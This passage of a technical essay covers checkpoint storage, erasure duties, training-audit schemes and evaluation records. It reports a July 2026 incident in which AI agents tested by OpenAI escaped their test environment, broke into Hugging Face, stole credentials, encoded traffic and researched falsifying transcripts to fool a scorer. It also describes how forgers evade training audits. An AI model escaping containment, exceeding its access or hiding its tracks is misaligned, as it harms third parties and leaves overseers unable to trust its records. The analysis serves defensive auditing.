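If the writer signed a manifest with the digest of every piece, the reader discards any piece that doesn't match its digest. Ateniese and colleagues likewise treat corrupted blocks as missing. If ten pieces are each stored on a different host and any four are enough to rebuild the archive, the reader needs only four honest hosts, even if the other six return corrupted pieces or nothing.

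Without digests, the reader has to compare the pieces to work out which are false. Suppose three of the ten hosts return false pieces. The true checkpoint then matches the seven honest pieces. A false checkpoint can match at most three of those, because any four pieces determine the file. Even if it also matches all three false pieces, its total is only six, so the reader can safely choose the version that matches seven. With four false pieces, a false checkpoint could match seven pieces while the true one matches only six.

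The general rule, if e hosts lie and s are silent, is that the reader can always recover the file when:

2e + s ≤ n − k.

A false answer from a host hinders recovery twice as much as a missing one, because it takes away support from the true version and can add support to a false one. For complete copies, where k is 1, more than half of the hosts that answer must be honest, but one correct copy is enough if there is a digest to check it against.

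A reader who has only the digest of the whole checkpoint is nearly as well off as one with a digest for every piece. The reader can try all 210 ways to choose four pieces out of ten and keep the result that matches the digest. This is slow for 40-gigabyte files, but it needs only four honest hosts instead of seven.

A related problem arises in secure computation, where several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their private inputs. If most of them are honest and can broadcast messages reliably, a protocol can guarantee that everyone receives the result. If half or more may be dishonest, the usual general guarantee is security with abort, which means that an honest party either gets the correct result or learns that the calculation has failed.

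Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that part of this limit is unavoidable, using the problem of flipping a coin over a network. Suppose Alice and Bo each choose a random bit, and the coin lands heads if the bits are equal. Alice first sends a digest of her bit combined with a long random number. The digest hides her bit from Bo and prevents her from changing it later. Bo then sends his bit, and Alice reveals hers.

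Alice can't lie about her bit, but she learns the result before Bo does. If it's tails and she wanted heads, she can claim that her connection failed. If Bo then flips a coin by himself, Alice gets heads three quarters of the time. If he refuses to continue, nobody gets a result. More rounds of messages reduce her advantage, but Cleve showed that with r rounds, one party can always bias the coin by at least an amount proportional to 1/r.

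A single host can deny a reader the file by not responding. If the writer stores one piece of the file on each of ten hosts, and any four pieces are enough to rebuild it, the reader can get the file even if six hosts are dishonest. This doesn't contradict Cleve's result, because the writer fixes the file before the hosts receive their pieces, whereas the outcome of the coin flip depends on a secret that only Alice has.

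### Storage that resists deletion

Write-once storage blocks changes to a file, including deletion, until a set date. Some tapes and discs enforce this physically, and cloud companies offer it as a setting. In the strictest versions, even the customer's own administrator can't shorten the period, so someone who steals the administrator's login can't erase the archive. But the cloud company owns the machines and could still lose the data or refuse to return it.

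An attacker on the network can't reach an offline copy, such as a tape in a locked cupboard. But the copy doesn't include anything written since the last backup, and the lab can't audit it remotely, so someone has to fetch the tape occasionally and check that it can still be read. The lab should also keep the tape in a different building from the original, or one fire could destroy both.

Delayed deletion is cheaper and more convenient. When someone asks to delete a file, the store hides it for perhaps 30 days before removing it, and the owner can cancel the request during that time. This works only if the owner notices and the person making the request can't also switch off the delay. If the store treats hidden files as missing when it answers a challenge, a daily audit will reveal a large deletion with about four weeks left to reverse it.

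Checkpoints suit write-once storage, since a training team rarely needs to edit an old one. But a long run can produce hundreds of large checkpoints, and the team has to pay for locked files until the lock expires. The team might reasonably lock every checkpoint for a week, and lock one checkpoint from each month for several years.

### Duties to erase

Corpora are harder to lock because the law may require their owners to delete some of the data. For example, European data protection law often lets people have their personal data erased, and an organisation normally has a month to respond. A project that has locked its corpus for five years can't comply by deleting the file.

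One solution is to encrypt each item with its own key, lock the encrypted corpus against deletion and keep the keys somewhere that allows deletion. To erase a photograph, the project destroys its key, which makes the locked copy unreadable. Whether a regulator will accept this as erasure is a legal question. The keys also become a new target, because an attacker who deletes them all makes the whole corpus unreadable. The keys for a million images take up only 32 megabytes, so they are easy to back up, but the project must then destroy an erased item's key in every backup.

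Spreading pieces across hosts also makes an item harder to erase. If each of ten hosts holds one piece and any four pieces can rebuild the item, at least seven hosts must delete theirs to make it unrecoverable. The project can't confirm these deletions, because an audit can show that a host has a file, but a host can claim to have deleted a file and still keep a copy.

A store can erase an item and still let readers check the others. In a Merkle tree, the store can delete the third image but keep its digest d₃, and every other image will still verify against the signed root. If the erased item was short, such as a phone number, someone could still identify it by hashing guesses and comparing them with the digest. The writer can prevent this by hashing each item together with its own random number, as Meiklejohn and colleagues do, provided the store deletes that number along with the item.

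A legal problem with a few items can make a whole corpus unavailable. LAION withdrew the LAION-5B index in December 2023 because it contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. For eight months, readers could get none of the index's 5.8 billion links from LAION. LAION eventually removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million.

Spare servers or extra copies wouldn't have solved this, because they would have contained the same links. A mirror that kept offering the old index would have helped people find illegal images. LAION also couldn't immediately remove only the bad entries, because it first had to find them.

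Researchers who had already downloaded the index still had the data, but they too had to stop using the illegal entries. Once the cleaned version came out, they could compare the two versions and delete any entries missing from the new one. The old digest still identifies the original index, but no responsible host should supply it, so a newcomer who wants to repeat an experiment that used it can't properly get exactly the same data.

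## Records that show how a checkpoint was trained

Suppose a company tells a regulator that it trained a model from scratch on a licensed corpus, and hands over the checkpoint, the corpus and signed digests of both. The digests show that neither has changed since the company signed the digests, but not that the company trained the model as it described. It could have used other data, or taken a competitor's weights and trained them for a few more steps. The public log that Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed has the same limitation.

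A trainer can provide evidence about the training itself in two main ways. It can keep a log of the run so that an auditor can repeat parts of it, or it can train on a processor that signs a statement of the computation it performed. Both must be prepared before training starts. The first also means keeping a large set of old checkpoints until the audit.

### Repeating part of the run

A training program adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the model's errors on a minibatch of examples. Anyone who has the weights from before a step, the minibatch and the settings can repeat that step.

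Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, based an audit on this. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove who had trained it. They also wanted a company that spreads training over strangers' computers to be able to check the work. A stranger who returns random numbers can ruin the run, which is a denial of service even if nobody gains a backdoor from it. The audit works like this:

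1. During training, the trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, the list of examples in each minibatch and digests of those examples.
2. The trainer encrypts this log so that only the auditor can read it, signs it, and can publish a timestamped record of it so that nobody else can claim to have had it first.
3. The auditor checks that the starting weights look random, or that they come from an earlier model with a valid log of its own.
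4. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), the auditor picks the stretches where the weights moved furthest. The auditor re-runs the k steps of each stretch and accepts it if the result is within a distance δ of the next saved weights.

The third step stops a thief from passing off stolen weights as random starting weights. Training quickly changes the weights in recognisable ways. In the researchers' tests, a small image classifier failed the check for randomness after an average of seven training steps, and a larger one failed after a single step.

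The tolerance δ is necessary because the same program rarely gives exactly the same weights twice. Small differences in how the hardware rounds and adds numbers build up over thousands of steps. Jia and colleagues measured this error on the small classifier and divided it by the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating one step gave 0.001. Repeating all 200 epochs, with the same starting weights and minibatches, gave 0.955, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated one would be. The audit therefore covers short stretches between checkpoints instead of the entire run.

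Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the error only to 0.569. They also slowed training and lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than a percentage point. Saving a checkpoint about once per epoch, which many teams already do, worked better.

If the corpus is private, the trainer can publish only the digests and later show the auditor the examples for the chosen stretches. But the requests add up over a long run. If the auditor repeats a share r of each of E epochs, the expected share of the corpus that the auditor sees is:

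1 − (1 − r)ᴱ.

When r is 1%, this is 87% over 200 epochs but only 1% over a single epoch, which is closer to how developers usually train large language models.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as honest training, but later researchers found ways to forge passing logs with less. According to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), forgers exploited their freedom to choose convenient starting weights that still looked random, and to make up or reorder training examples so that the steps led to the weights they wanted. The rule for choosing which stretches of training to check seems to be another weakness, because a forger who knows that the auditor checks only the largest changes can try to keep the forged changes small.

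### Tying the run to its data

Choi and colleagues take both freedoms away. A training program normally starts from a seed, a number from which it derives the initial weights and the order of the examples. In their proposal, the trainer has to compute the seed from the corpus:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r).

Here d₁ to dₐ are the items in the corpus, H is a hash function, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses, which allows several runs on the same corpus. Changing one character in one document gives an unrelated seed, and so different starting weights and a different training order. A trainer who wants to swap in a more respectable corpus after the run can only search by trial and error for one whose seed matches the order in which the model learned.

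The auditor then needs a cheap way to tell whether the checkpoints reflect that order. Choi and colleagues found that a language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. They measure this for a document d and weights W as:

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d),

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. On average, M is highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trains on d, and then it slowly fades. The auditor can test a small sample from each stretch and see whether the peak comes at the right checkpoint.

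The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The researchers trained it for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. Fake checkpoints made by blending two real ones lacked the peaks. When the researchers joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized the text the model had supposedly been trained on earlier. With a 1% sample, the new tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

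The same measure can reveal skipped data. Suppose the auditor records how much M changes over one stretch for a set of held-out documents, and notes the level below which the lowest 10% fall. Documents that the model did train on will rarely be that low, say 1% of the time. If the trainer secretly skipped half the documents in the stretch, the share below that level becomes:

(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 1%) = 5.5%.

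Dividing by 10% gives an upper limit of 55% on the share of documents skipped. In the GPT-2 tests, this limit was consistently lower for honest stretches than for stretches with as little as 5% missing.

Secretly added data is much harder to find, because the auditor can't test for documents they have never seen. Re-running a stretch of training exposes it. When the researchers mixed 5% computer code into one stretch of ordinary web text, the weights moved noticeably further than usual, and re-running that stretch gave a clear mismatch. But they acknowledge that a trainer who adds a modest amount of data to a few stretches would escape detection. Their method can't yet detect copyright violations or a planted backdoor. This is a serious gap for a regulator, since a company with something to hide is more likely to have used extra data than to have skipped data it declared.

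The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody can compute a seed from data that doesn't exist yet. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how companies train language models, so for many models this kind of audit could cover only the earlier stages of training.

### Surprise checks

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) chooses the segments at random, so a forger can't know in advance where the auditor will look. The trainer first posts a blueprint that fixes the dataset, the model's design and the settings. At the end of each epoch, the trainer hashes that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and posts the root on a public ledger. The segments are drawn only after the root is posted, using a number that nobody could have known before, such as the digest of the ledger's next block.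 The auditor re-runs the k segments drawn over the whole run.

The formula for sampling blocks of a stored archive applies here too. If a share s of the segments is fabricated, the auditor catches the fabrication with a probability of at least:

P = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

To have a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fabricated, the auditor needs:

0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.05, so k ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4.

That means 29 segments. On the researchers' small models, re-running them would take between one and four seconds.

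Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of small neural network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Their simulated cheats tampered with the weight updates, corrupted the training data, or trained for only part of the run and made up the rest. The F1 scores were 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976. F1 combines the share of cheating runs that the method catches with the share of its rejections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Rejecting every run would have scored 0.40. The method wrongly rejected none of the honest runs for two of the networks and 4.4% of them for the third.

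The auditor caught every run with tampered updates or corrupted data, because those changes affected every segment. It missed only runs with fabricated training. When it checked ten segments per run, it accepted 31% to 47% of the runs in which a tenth of the training was fabricated, depending on the network. The formula gives a maximum of 35%. Most of the excess seems to be due to chance in which segments were drawn, but in one case the auditor drew a partly fabricated segment and still accepted it. The trainer had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, and the tolerance was too loose to detect the other 15.

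Verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again. This includes a full training run by the auditor, which provides typical statistics to compare with the trainer's, and fitting a statistical model to make the comparison. In these tests, re-running segments without the comparison worked as well as using both on two of the networks, and slightly better on the third. The auditor still needs the full training run, though, because they also use it to set the tolerance. After that run, checking the segments of each submission takes less than 1.5 seconds.

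Drawing checkpoints at random after each epoch saves storage but can weaken security. The trainer can delete the checkpoints that were not chosen, which cuts the storage needed by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of draws is fixed at ten and all ten have been made by the middle of the run, the trainer knows that nobody will check the second half. The formula holds only if the draws stay hidden until the trainer has committed to the whole run, and until then the trainer can't delete anything. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the trainer can't use past draws to predict future ones.

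They have not yet built the ledger, and they did not test forgers who design logs specifically to pass re-execution. As described, their protocol also doesn't check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, so a trainer could submit the log of one run with the model from another. Comparing the digest at the end of each segment with the one at the start of the next would prevent this. Small changes remain hard to catch, because if a trainer plants a backdoor in one segment, the auditor has only a 1.5% to 12% chance of selecting that segment.

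### Proofs that keep the data and weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. A trainer could use one to prove that every training step was computed correctly on a particular corpus, without showing the auditor the corpus or the weights. The auditor would not have to re-run any training, and the trainer could delete the old checkpoints once the proof was finished.

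However, these proofs take a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves complete training steps, needs about 15 minutes per step for the image classifier VGG-11. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps, the number in the GPT-2 experiment, would take about 187 days.

Proving a limited form of fine-tuning is faster. In LoRA, a common method, the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small matrices added to them. *VeriLoRA* (2025) claims to be the first zero-knowledge system for proving LoRA fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 or 31 seconds of proving per step, depending on the size of the added matrices, so proving 10,000 steps would take roughly two to four days. The proof is about four megabytes, and a laptop can check it in a fifth of a second.

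Liang and colleagues reach a much larger scale by instead proving how well a model's finished weights predict some test text. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the trainer can't adjust them to suit it. Proving the main operations for a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds. But the proof shows only how the checkpoint performs on that text, so a stolen checkpoint would pass as easily as an honestly trained one. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

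### Hardware that signs the record

A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates a program from whoever operates the machine. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that an administrator can't read it. It also hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. An auditor who checks this signed statement, called an attestation, learns which program was running. If the program hashes its inputs and outputs, the attestation can cover those too. The same method works for evaluations.

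Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, applied this to the whole process of making a model. They work at Intel, and their prototype uses Intel's TDX, which isolates an entire virtual machine. A small program runs beside the training job and hashes every dataset and model that enters or leaves it. At the end of each stage, such as data preparation or fine-tuning, the program signs a record of the stage and adds that record to a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor log. Each record contains the digests of its inputs' records, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to the original data.

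Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model. In preliminary results, Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training. That is far less than repeating the run would add, and the auditor doesn't need to see the data. But TDX covers only the main processor, while graphics processors do most of the computation in training a large model. The researchers leave fuller protection of those to newer hardware.

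The auditor also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware, which may be in a building the trainer owns. *Atlas* does not address physical attacks. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published several such attacks on Intel and AMD processors. They placed inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory to read or alter the data passing through. Some of the attacks recovered the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With such a key, a dishonest trainer could sign a convincing record of a training run that never took place. Both manufacturers responded that their products were not designed to withstand this kind of physical access.

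*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, assumes that a determined owner can defeat a chip's attestation, so it relies on inspectors to examine a random sample of chips for damage. Inspectors would have to examine around 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations by an owner with 100,000 chips. But some of the devices used in the 2025 attacks sat between a memory module and its socket, where an owner could probably remove them before an inspector arrived.

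Even untampered hardware does not protect against denial of service by its operator. Intel and AMD both exclude this from the threats their isolated virtual machines are meant to prevent. The operator decides how much processor time and memory the program gets, and can switch off the machine at any moment. A hostile cloud company might be unable to forge a training record but could easily prevent one from being produced by stopping the job just before it signs the record. If the program encrypts its checkpoints with a key that never leaves the machine, destroying the machine also makes those checkpoints unreadable.

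### When checkpoints are missing

An auditor can re-run only what the trainer still has. Suppose a company trains a model over 200 epochs and saves a 40-gigabyte checkpoint after each. The checkpoints take up eight terabytes, and nobody needs them for ordinary work. When a regulator asks for an audit three years later, the company still has the signed digests but no longer has some of the checkpoints.

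Losing a single checkpoint may not matter much. If the 60th is missing, the auditor can start from the 59th, run two epochs and compare the result with the 61st, with a somewhat larger tolerance for noise. Longer gaps are harder to check because the noise keeps growing. If only the first and last checkpoints remain, the auditor would have to repeat the entire run, and Jia and colleagues' results show that even an honest trainer's model would then look almost unrelated to the auditor's.

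The auditor needs a rule for missing records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* compares its inspections to a financial audit and treats refusing to cooperate as "an indication of guilt". In its design, the chips record only digests of the weights, and the trainer must store the full weights until an auditor asks for them. If the trainer can't produce them, the auditor has no technical way to tell a failed disk from a deliberate deletion.

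Suppose a disk failure has destroyed 2% of an honest trainer's segments, and the auditor draws 29 and treats any missing segment as a failure. The trainer fails with a probability of:

1 − 0.98²⁹ ≈ 44%.

Excusing missing segments is no better, because a trainer who fabricated a tenth of the run could delete exactly those segments and blame a disk failure. Every segment the auditor could still re-run would be genuine.

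The auditor can compromise by drawing more segments, say 200, and accepting up to ten missing ones. The honest trainer who lost 2% then fails less than 1% of the time, and a forger who deleted 10% passes less than 1% of the time. But a forger who fabricates and deletes only 2% is as likely to pass as the honest trainer. Any tolerance for accidental loss also allows forgeries of the same size, and forging a small part of a run may be enough to plant a backdoor.

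A strict rule also gives outsiders a way to attack the company that trained the model. An intruder who can't alter the model could delete its training log, and the company could then no longer prove that the model is sound, even though it is. If customers or regulators insist on proof, the company has to withdraw the model.

Developers can also fail an audit because someone else lost a log. Most start from an existing model, and Jia and colleagues require a valid log for that model as well. If its publisher has deleted the log, the developer can't claim to have started from random weights instead, because the starting weights would fail the check for randomness. Even when every log survives, the chance of failure grows with each earlier model. If each log has a 95% chance of passing, a model built on two earlier ones has a 0.95³, or 86%, chance of passing all three checks.

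Deleting checkpoints during training, as in *SciCheck*, limits later audits in a similar way. An auditor with new suspicions three years later can check only the segments that were drawn for the first audit.

One remedy is for the trainer to give up control of the evidence during training, either by sending encrypted checkpoints to several independent hosts or by locking them against deletion until the audit ends. The auditor should avoid making training depend on the transfer. In one version of the *Chinchilla* proposal, a chip sends each digest to a central server and can't resume work until the server confirms receipt, so anyone who can keep that server offline could halt every training run it monitors.

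Another remedy is to rely on attestations signed at the end of each segment. An attestation is far smaller than a checkpoint, so the trainer can keep copies in many places and give one to the auditor immediately. The auditor could then accept the attestation wherever the checkpoint is missing. But a trainer who had compromised the signing hardware could forge attestations for fabricated segments and delete the checkpoints that would have exposed them.

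## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a model hub that stores files from a very large number of unrelated users. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public model or dataset, and they probably had not. But it seems to have relied on a search of its records, which is weaker evidence than comparing the files with digests that the agents could not have reached.

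### The course of the intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, using a set of tests called ExploitGym, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents escaped from the test environment on 9 July. Two days later they entered Hugging Face's production systems through a malicious dataset, then obtained internal datasets and several service credentials. They also ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's report as cited in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

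Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI announced on 21 July that they were its own. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could have done either without changing anyone's model.

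### Hugging Face's findings

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had "found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (small applications that run on the site). It also reported that its own software, meaning published packages and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run), "was verified clean".

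Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, and no "other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected".

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists more detailed findings from the same account. The agents had gained write access to source code, but Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. The container images and packages matched their expected digests. noze also reports that the agents read an internal database but never wrote to it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts this more narrowly, as no database write from the nodes (machines) that Hugging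 Face examined. The narrower version is safer to rely on, since it doesn't cover machines that nobody examined.

"No evidence of tampering" allows for tampering that left no trace, while "not affected" rules it out. Before the longer account came out, cloudmagazin (2026) was already reporting that Hugging Face had "explicitly confirmed" that public models were unaffected. Hugging Face's own summary later went from the weaker claim to the stronger one in much the same way, although it also explains that the reconstruction covers only the actions the company could recover.

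Hugging Face made its wording more cautious in at least one place. The copy of the summary in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* says the five datasets held solutions to the tests. On 30 July, Hugging Face changed the wording to say that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the tests and their solutions.

After an intrusion, a hub can support a claim about its files with evidence of three different strengths:

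- No evidence found: investigators looked for tampering and did not see any. They could be wrong if the intruder left no trace or if they missed it.
- Digests compared with an independent copy: the files match digests that someone kept outside the intruder's reach. An intruder would have to change that copy too, or find a second preimage.
- Signatures checked against keys the hub does not hold: the files match what their publishers signed. An intruder would have to steal a publisher's key or account, and controlling the hub would not be enough.

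Hugging Face's finding about public models is the weakest kind. Its finding about its own software may be the middle kind, depending on where it stored the expected digests.

### What a search can miss

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from the agents' own logs, which it retrieved from an outside machine they had used as a base. It matched these actions with its own records. The agents had administrator rights on that machine, so they could have edited or deleted logs there. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, though to get past the scorer. noze also lists "cleanup" among the agents' activities on the last day. Hugging Face's own records are better evidence if the agents could not write to them.

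Investigators also have to be able to read what they find. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after working out the encoding. Hugging Face eventually deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted material.

Outsiders can check a small part of this account. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes a copy of two public repositories where the agents stored working files. The copy contains 510 of the repositories' 544 objects, with upload times spanning less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

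The best reason to believe that the public models are intact is that the agents had no apparent reason to change them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's longer account, noted that every destructive cloud command the agents issued was set to run only as a simulation (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). But this is evidence only about these agents, and the same search would be much less reassuring if an intruder had wanted to hide a backdoor in a popular model.

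### What the hub's own digests can show

Each model or dataset on Hugging Face is a repository managed with git. Every commit has an identifier, a digest computed from the repository's contents and the previous commit's identifier. Large weight files are stored separately, and the repository holds a small pointer file for each one, containing its SHA-256 digest and size. Changing any byte of a checkpoint therefore changes the commit identifier, much as it would change the root of a Merkle tree. The identifiers still use SHA-1, but finding a second preimage for it remains infeasible.

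Suppose an intruder alters the third weight file of the 40-gigabyte checkpoint from earlier. If they can write only to the file storage, the altered file no longer matches its pointer, and anyone who hashes it will notice. An intruder who can also write to the repository can put the new digest in the pointer file, create a new commit and point "main", the version most readers ask for, to that commit. Every digest on the hub then matches the altered files, so Hugging Face would find nothing wrong if it checked its files against its own list.

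A reader who recorded the old commit identifier before the intrusion is much safer, provided their program hashes what it receives. A script on DEV Community requests a full commit identifier and refuses some suspicious files, but it relies on the download library to hash the weights. If the library just saves whatever arrives, a compromised hub could send altered weights in response to a request for the right commit.

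The publisher might notice too, because their own copy of the repository has the old history and git would report a conflict the next time they tried to upload. But a team that has moved on to a newer model may never upload to the old repository again.

The hub's digests are strong evidence only if somebody else had a copy of them before the intrusion. For Hugging Face's Python packages, outsiders can use PyPI's published digests. noze does not explain where the expected digests for the container images came from. If they came from a build system that the agents could write to, the match is much weaker evidence.

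It would not be expensive to keep such a copy for every public model. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of public model repositories at 3,273,389 on 26 November 2026. With one 32-byte digest for each, the whole list takes up:

3,273,389 × 32 bytes ≈ 105 megabytes.

Hugging Face could send this list to several outside organisations every day, or record its digest in a transparency log. After an intrusion, it would compare the current list with the last one from before the intrusion, then rehash the files to check that they match. Faisal reports that the repositories of GGUF files alone hold 2.56 petabytes. At the hashing speed Dhekne measured, one processor core would need about 91 days to hash them, but a thousand cores would need a little over two hours if the storage could supply the data fast enough.

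Checking a random sample would save work but could easily miss a targeted attack. Suppose an intruder altered ten models, and the hub checks a fraction q of its repositories. To have a 95% chance of including at least one altered model, it needs:

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ ≥ 0.95, so q ≥ 26%.

That is about 850,000 repositories.

The problem with comparing complete lists is that it also turns up every legitimate change since the older list. Digests can't show whether a publisher made a commit or an intruder made it with the publisher's stolen token, so the hub would have to ask the publishers, many of whom would probably not reply. A publisher's signature would settle most of these cases, but the earlier figures on model signing suggest that few models have one.

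### Harmful files that nobody altered

The malicious dataset that let the agents in would have passed any digest check, because it was exactly what its uploader sent. It did harm because of how Hugging Face's software processed it, and the company has since fixed the software.

People who download models face the same problem. Faisal describes a security researcher who scanned every public model on the hub and found five GGUF repositories containing a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. Only someone who inspected the contents could have found the trojan.

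### Depending on one hub

The intrusion seems to have caused little loss of service at Hugging Face. The company apologised for "any disruption" but did not mention an outage. It rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents caused an outage at OpenAI, where they compromised an internal package server in early July.

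Hugging Face also recommended that users replace their access tokens. Replacing a token can interrupt work, because an overnight job that uses the old one can no longer download a private checkpoint. Since this was only a recommendation, users could choose a convenient time. The company had to act faster with its own stolen credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked for help revoking the credentials it had found on 20 July, Hugging Face had already revoked them.

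Hugging Face appears to have kept serving files throughout, so people who downloaded a model between 11 and 16 July had no warning that an intruder had been inside the hub. It could have closed the site until someone had checked everything, much as Debian's administrators froze development in 2003. That would have cut users off from millions of models when there was no evidence that any had changed. Staying open seems better for most users, but someone about to use a new download in a hospital or a power station could reasonably have waited.

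Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents obtained sweeping privileges on Hugging Face's systems. An intruder with similar access who wanted to destroy files could have done far more damage. How many files would have survived an attempt to delete them depends on whether the hub has backups that the stolen credentials could not reach.

The hub's owner can also make a file unavailable, often for good reasons. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks. Nvidia's purchase of the company gives one of the largest firms in the industry control over such decisions for millions of other people's files.

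Some models have copies outside Hugging Face, though nobody seems to have counted how many. Some publishers also post their models on Kaggle, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue or ModelScope, a hub run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Many users have copies on their own disks, because Hugging Face's download library keeps the files it fetches. These copies can remain after a model is removed from Hugging Face, whether or not that is desirable. Faisal reports that one of the files with the trojan was still available from Ollama, another site that distributes models, after Hugging Face had disabled the original.

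A mirror that fetches each file from Hugging Face on request may fail when Hugging Face does, and one that automatically copies every change will copy an intruder's changes too. Readers who want to use another site's copy should also record the SHA-256 digest of each file. A commit identifier usually won't match there, because it also depends on the repository's history.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models from Anthropic, but Forlini reports that the models' safety guardrails blocked much of the work. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that they could run on their own machines. According to noze, they used a quantized copy called nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4, which has the form of a repository name on Hugging Face's own hub. Anyone using a model from a compromised hub to investigate it should first check the model against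 a digest from before the intrusion, in case the intruder has altered the model too.

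## Evaluation records and who is allowed to write them

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed the July intrusion partly from logs that the agents could have edited. Evaluation records have the same weakness whenever the tested model, or a company that wants a good score, can influence what goes into them. A digest or signature can reveal only changes made after someone computes it, so a reader also needs to know who could write to the file before then.

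### What a record has to contain

Suppose a company claims that version 7 of its model refused 98% of dangerous requests in a test last March. A score alone is hard to interpret a year later, because small differences in method change it. For example, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports 58.9% accuracy for a small Llama model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The developer reported 66.7%, and the paper attributes the gap to the developer's prompts, which included five worked examples.

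To support the company's claim, the record should therefore include:

- the digest of the checkpoint, and of any template or wrapper that affects its answers
- the digest of the test items, and the settings for the run
- every prompt, response and tool call
- the scores, and the version of the program that computed them
- the hardware and software, the start and end times, and who ran the test

A summary can't replace the full transcripts. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read in six days, so they gave much of the work to AI agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators could correct such mistakes only because they still had the originals.

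EvalHub, an open-source program for running tests on language models, has a fairly complete format for recording most of this. Its job specification lists the model, the benchmark and the settings. The results include each score, the number of examples and the duration. An "environment card" with 26 fields describes the hardware, software and model. If nobody fills in the card, EvalHub collects what it can and records the share of fields it completed.

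The job specification identifies the model only by a web address and a name. If someone loads different weights behind the same address, the specification doesn't change. The server that loads the weights could prevent this confusion by hashing them and adding the digest to the record.

### Results stored by digest

EvalHub keeps its results in a database and can also send them to MLflow, a program that many teams use to track experiments. In June 2026 the software company Red Hat, which includes EvalHub in its AI products, explained that this isn't enough for an audit because users can delete or overwrite MLflow entries, and rebuilding the server can lose them. This rarely matters to a team comparing settings from week to week, but if someone changes "fail" to "pass" before a regulator's visit, the database alone may not show the change.

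EvalHub therefore offers an optional export to a registry, a server that stores files in the OCI format originally designed for container images. The export has six steps:

1. EvalHub takes the directory where the test program wrote its scores, raw outputs and logs.
2. It packs the files into an OCI artefact.
3. It logs in to the registry.
4. It uploads the artefact.
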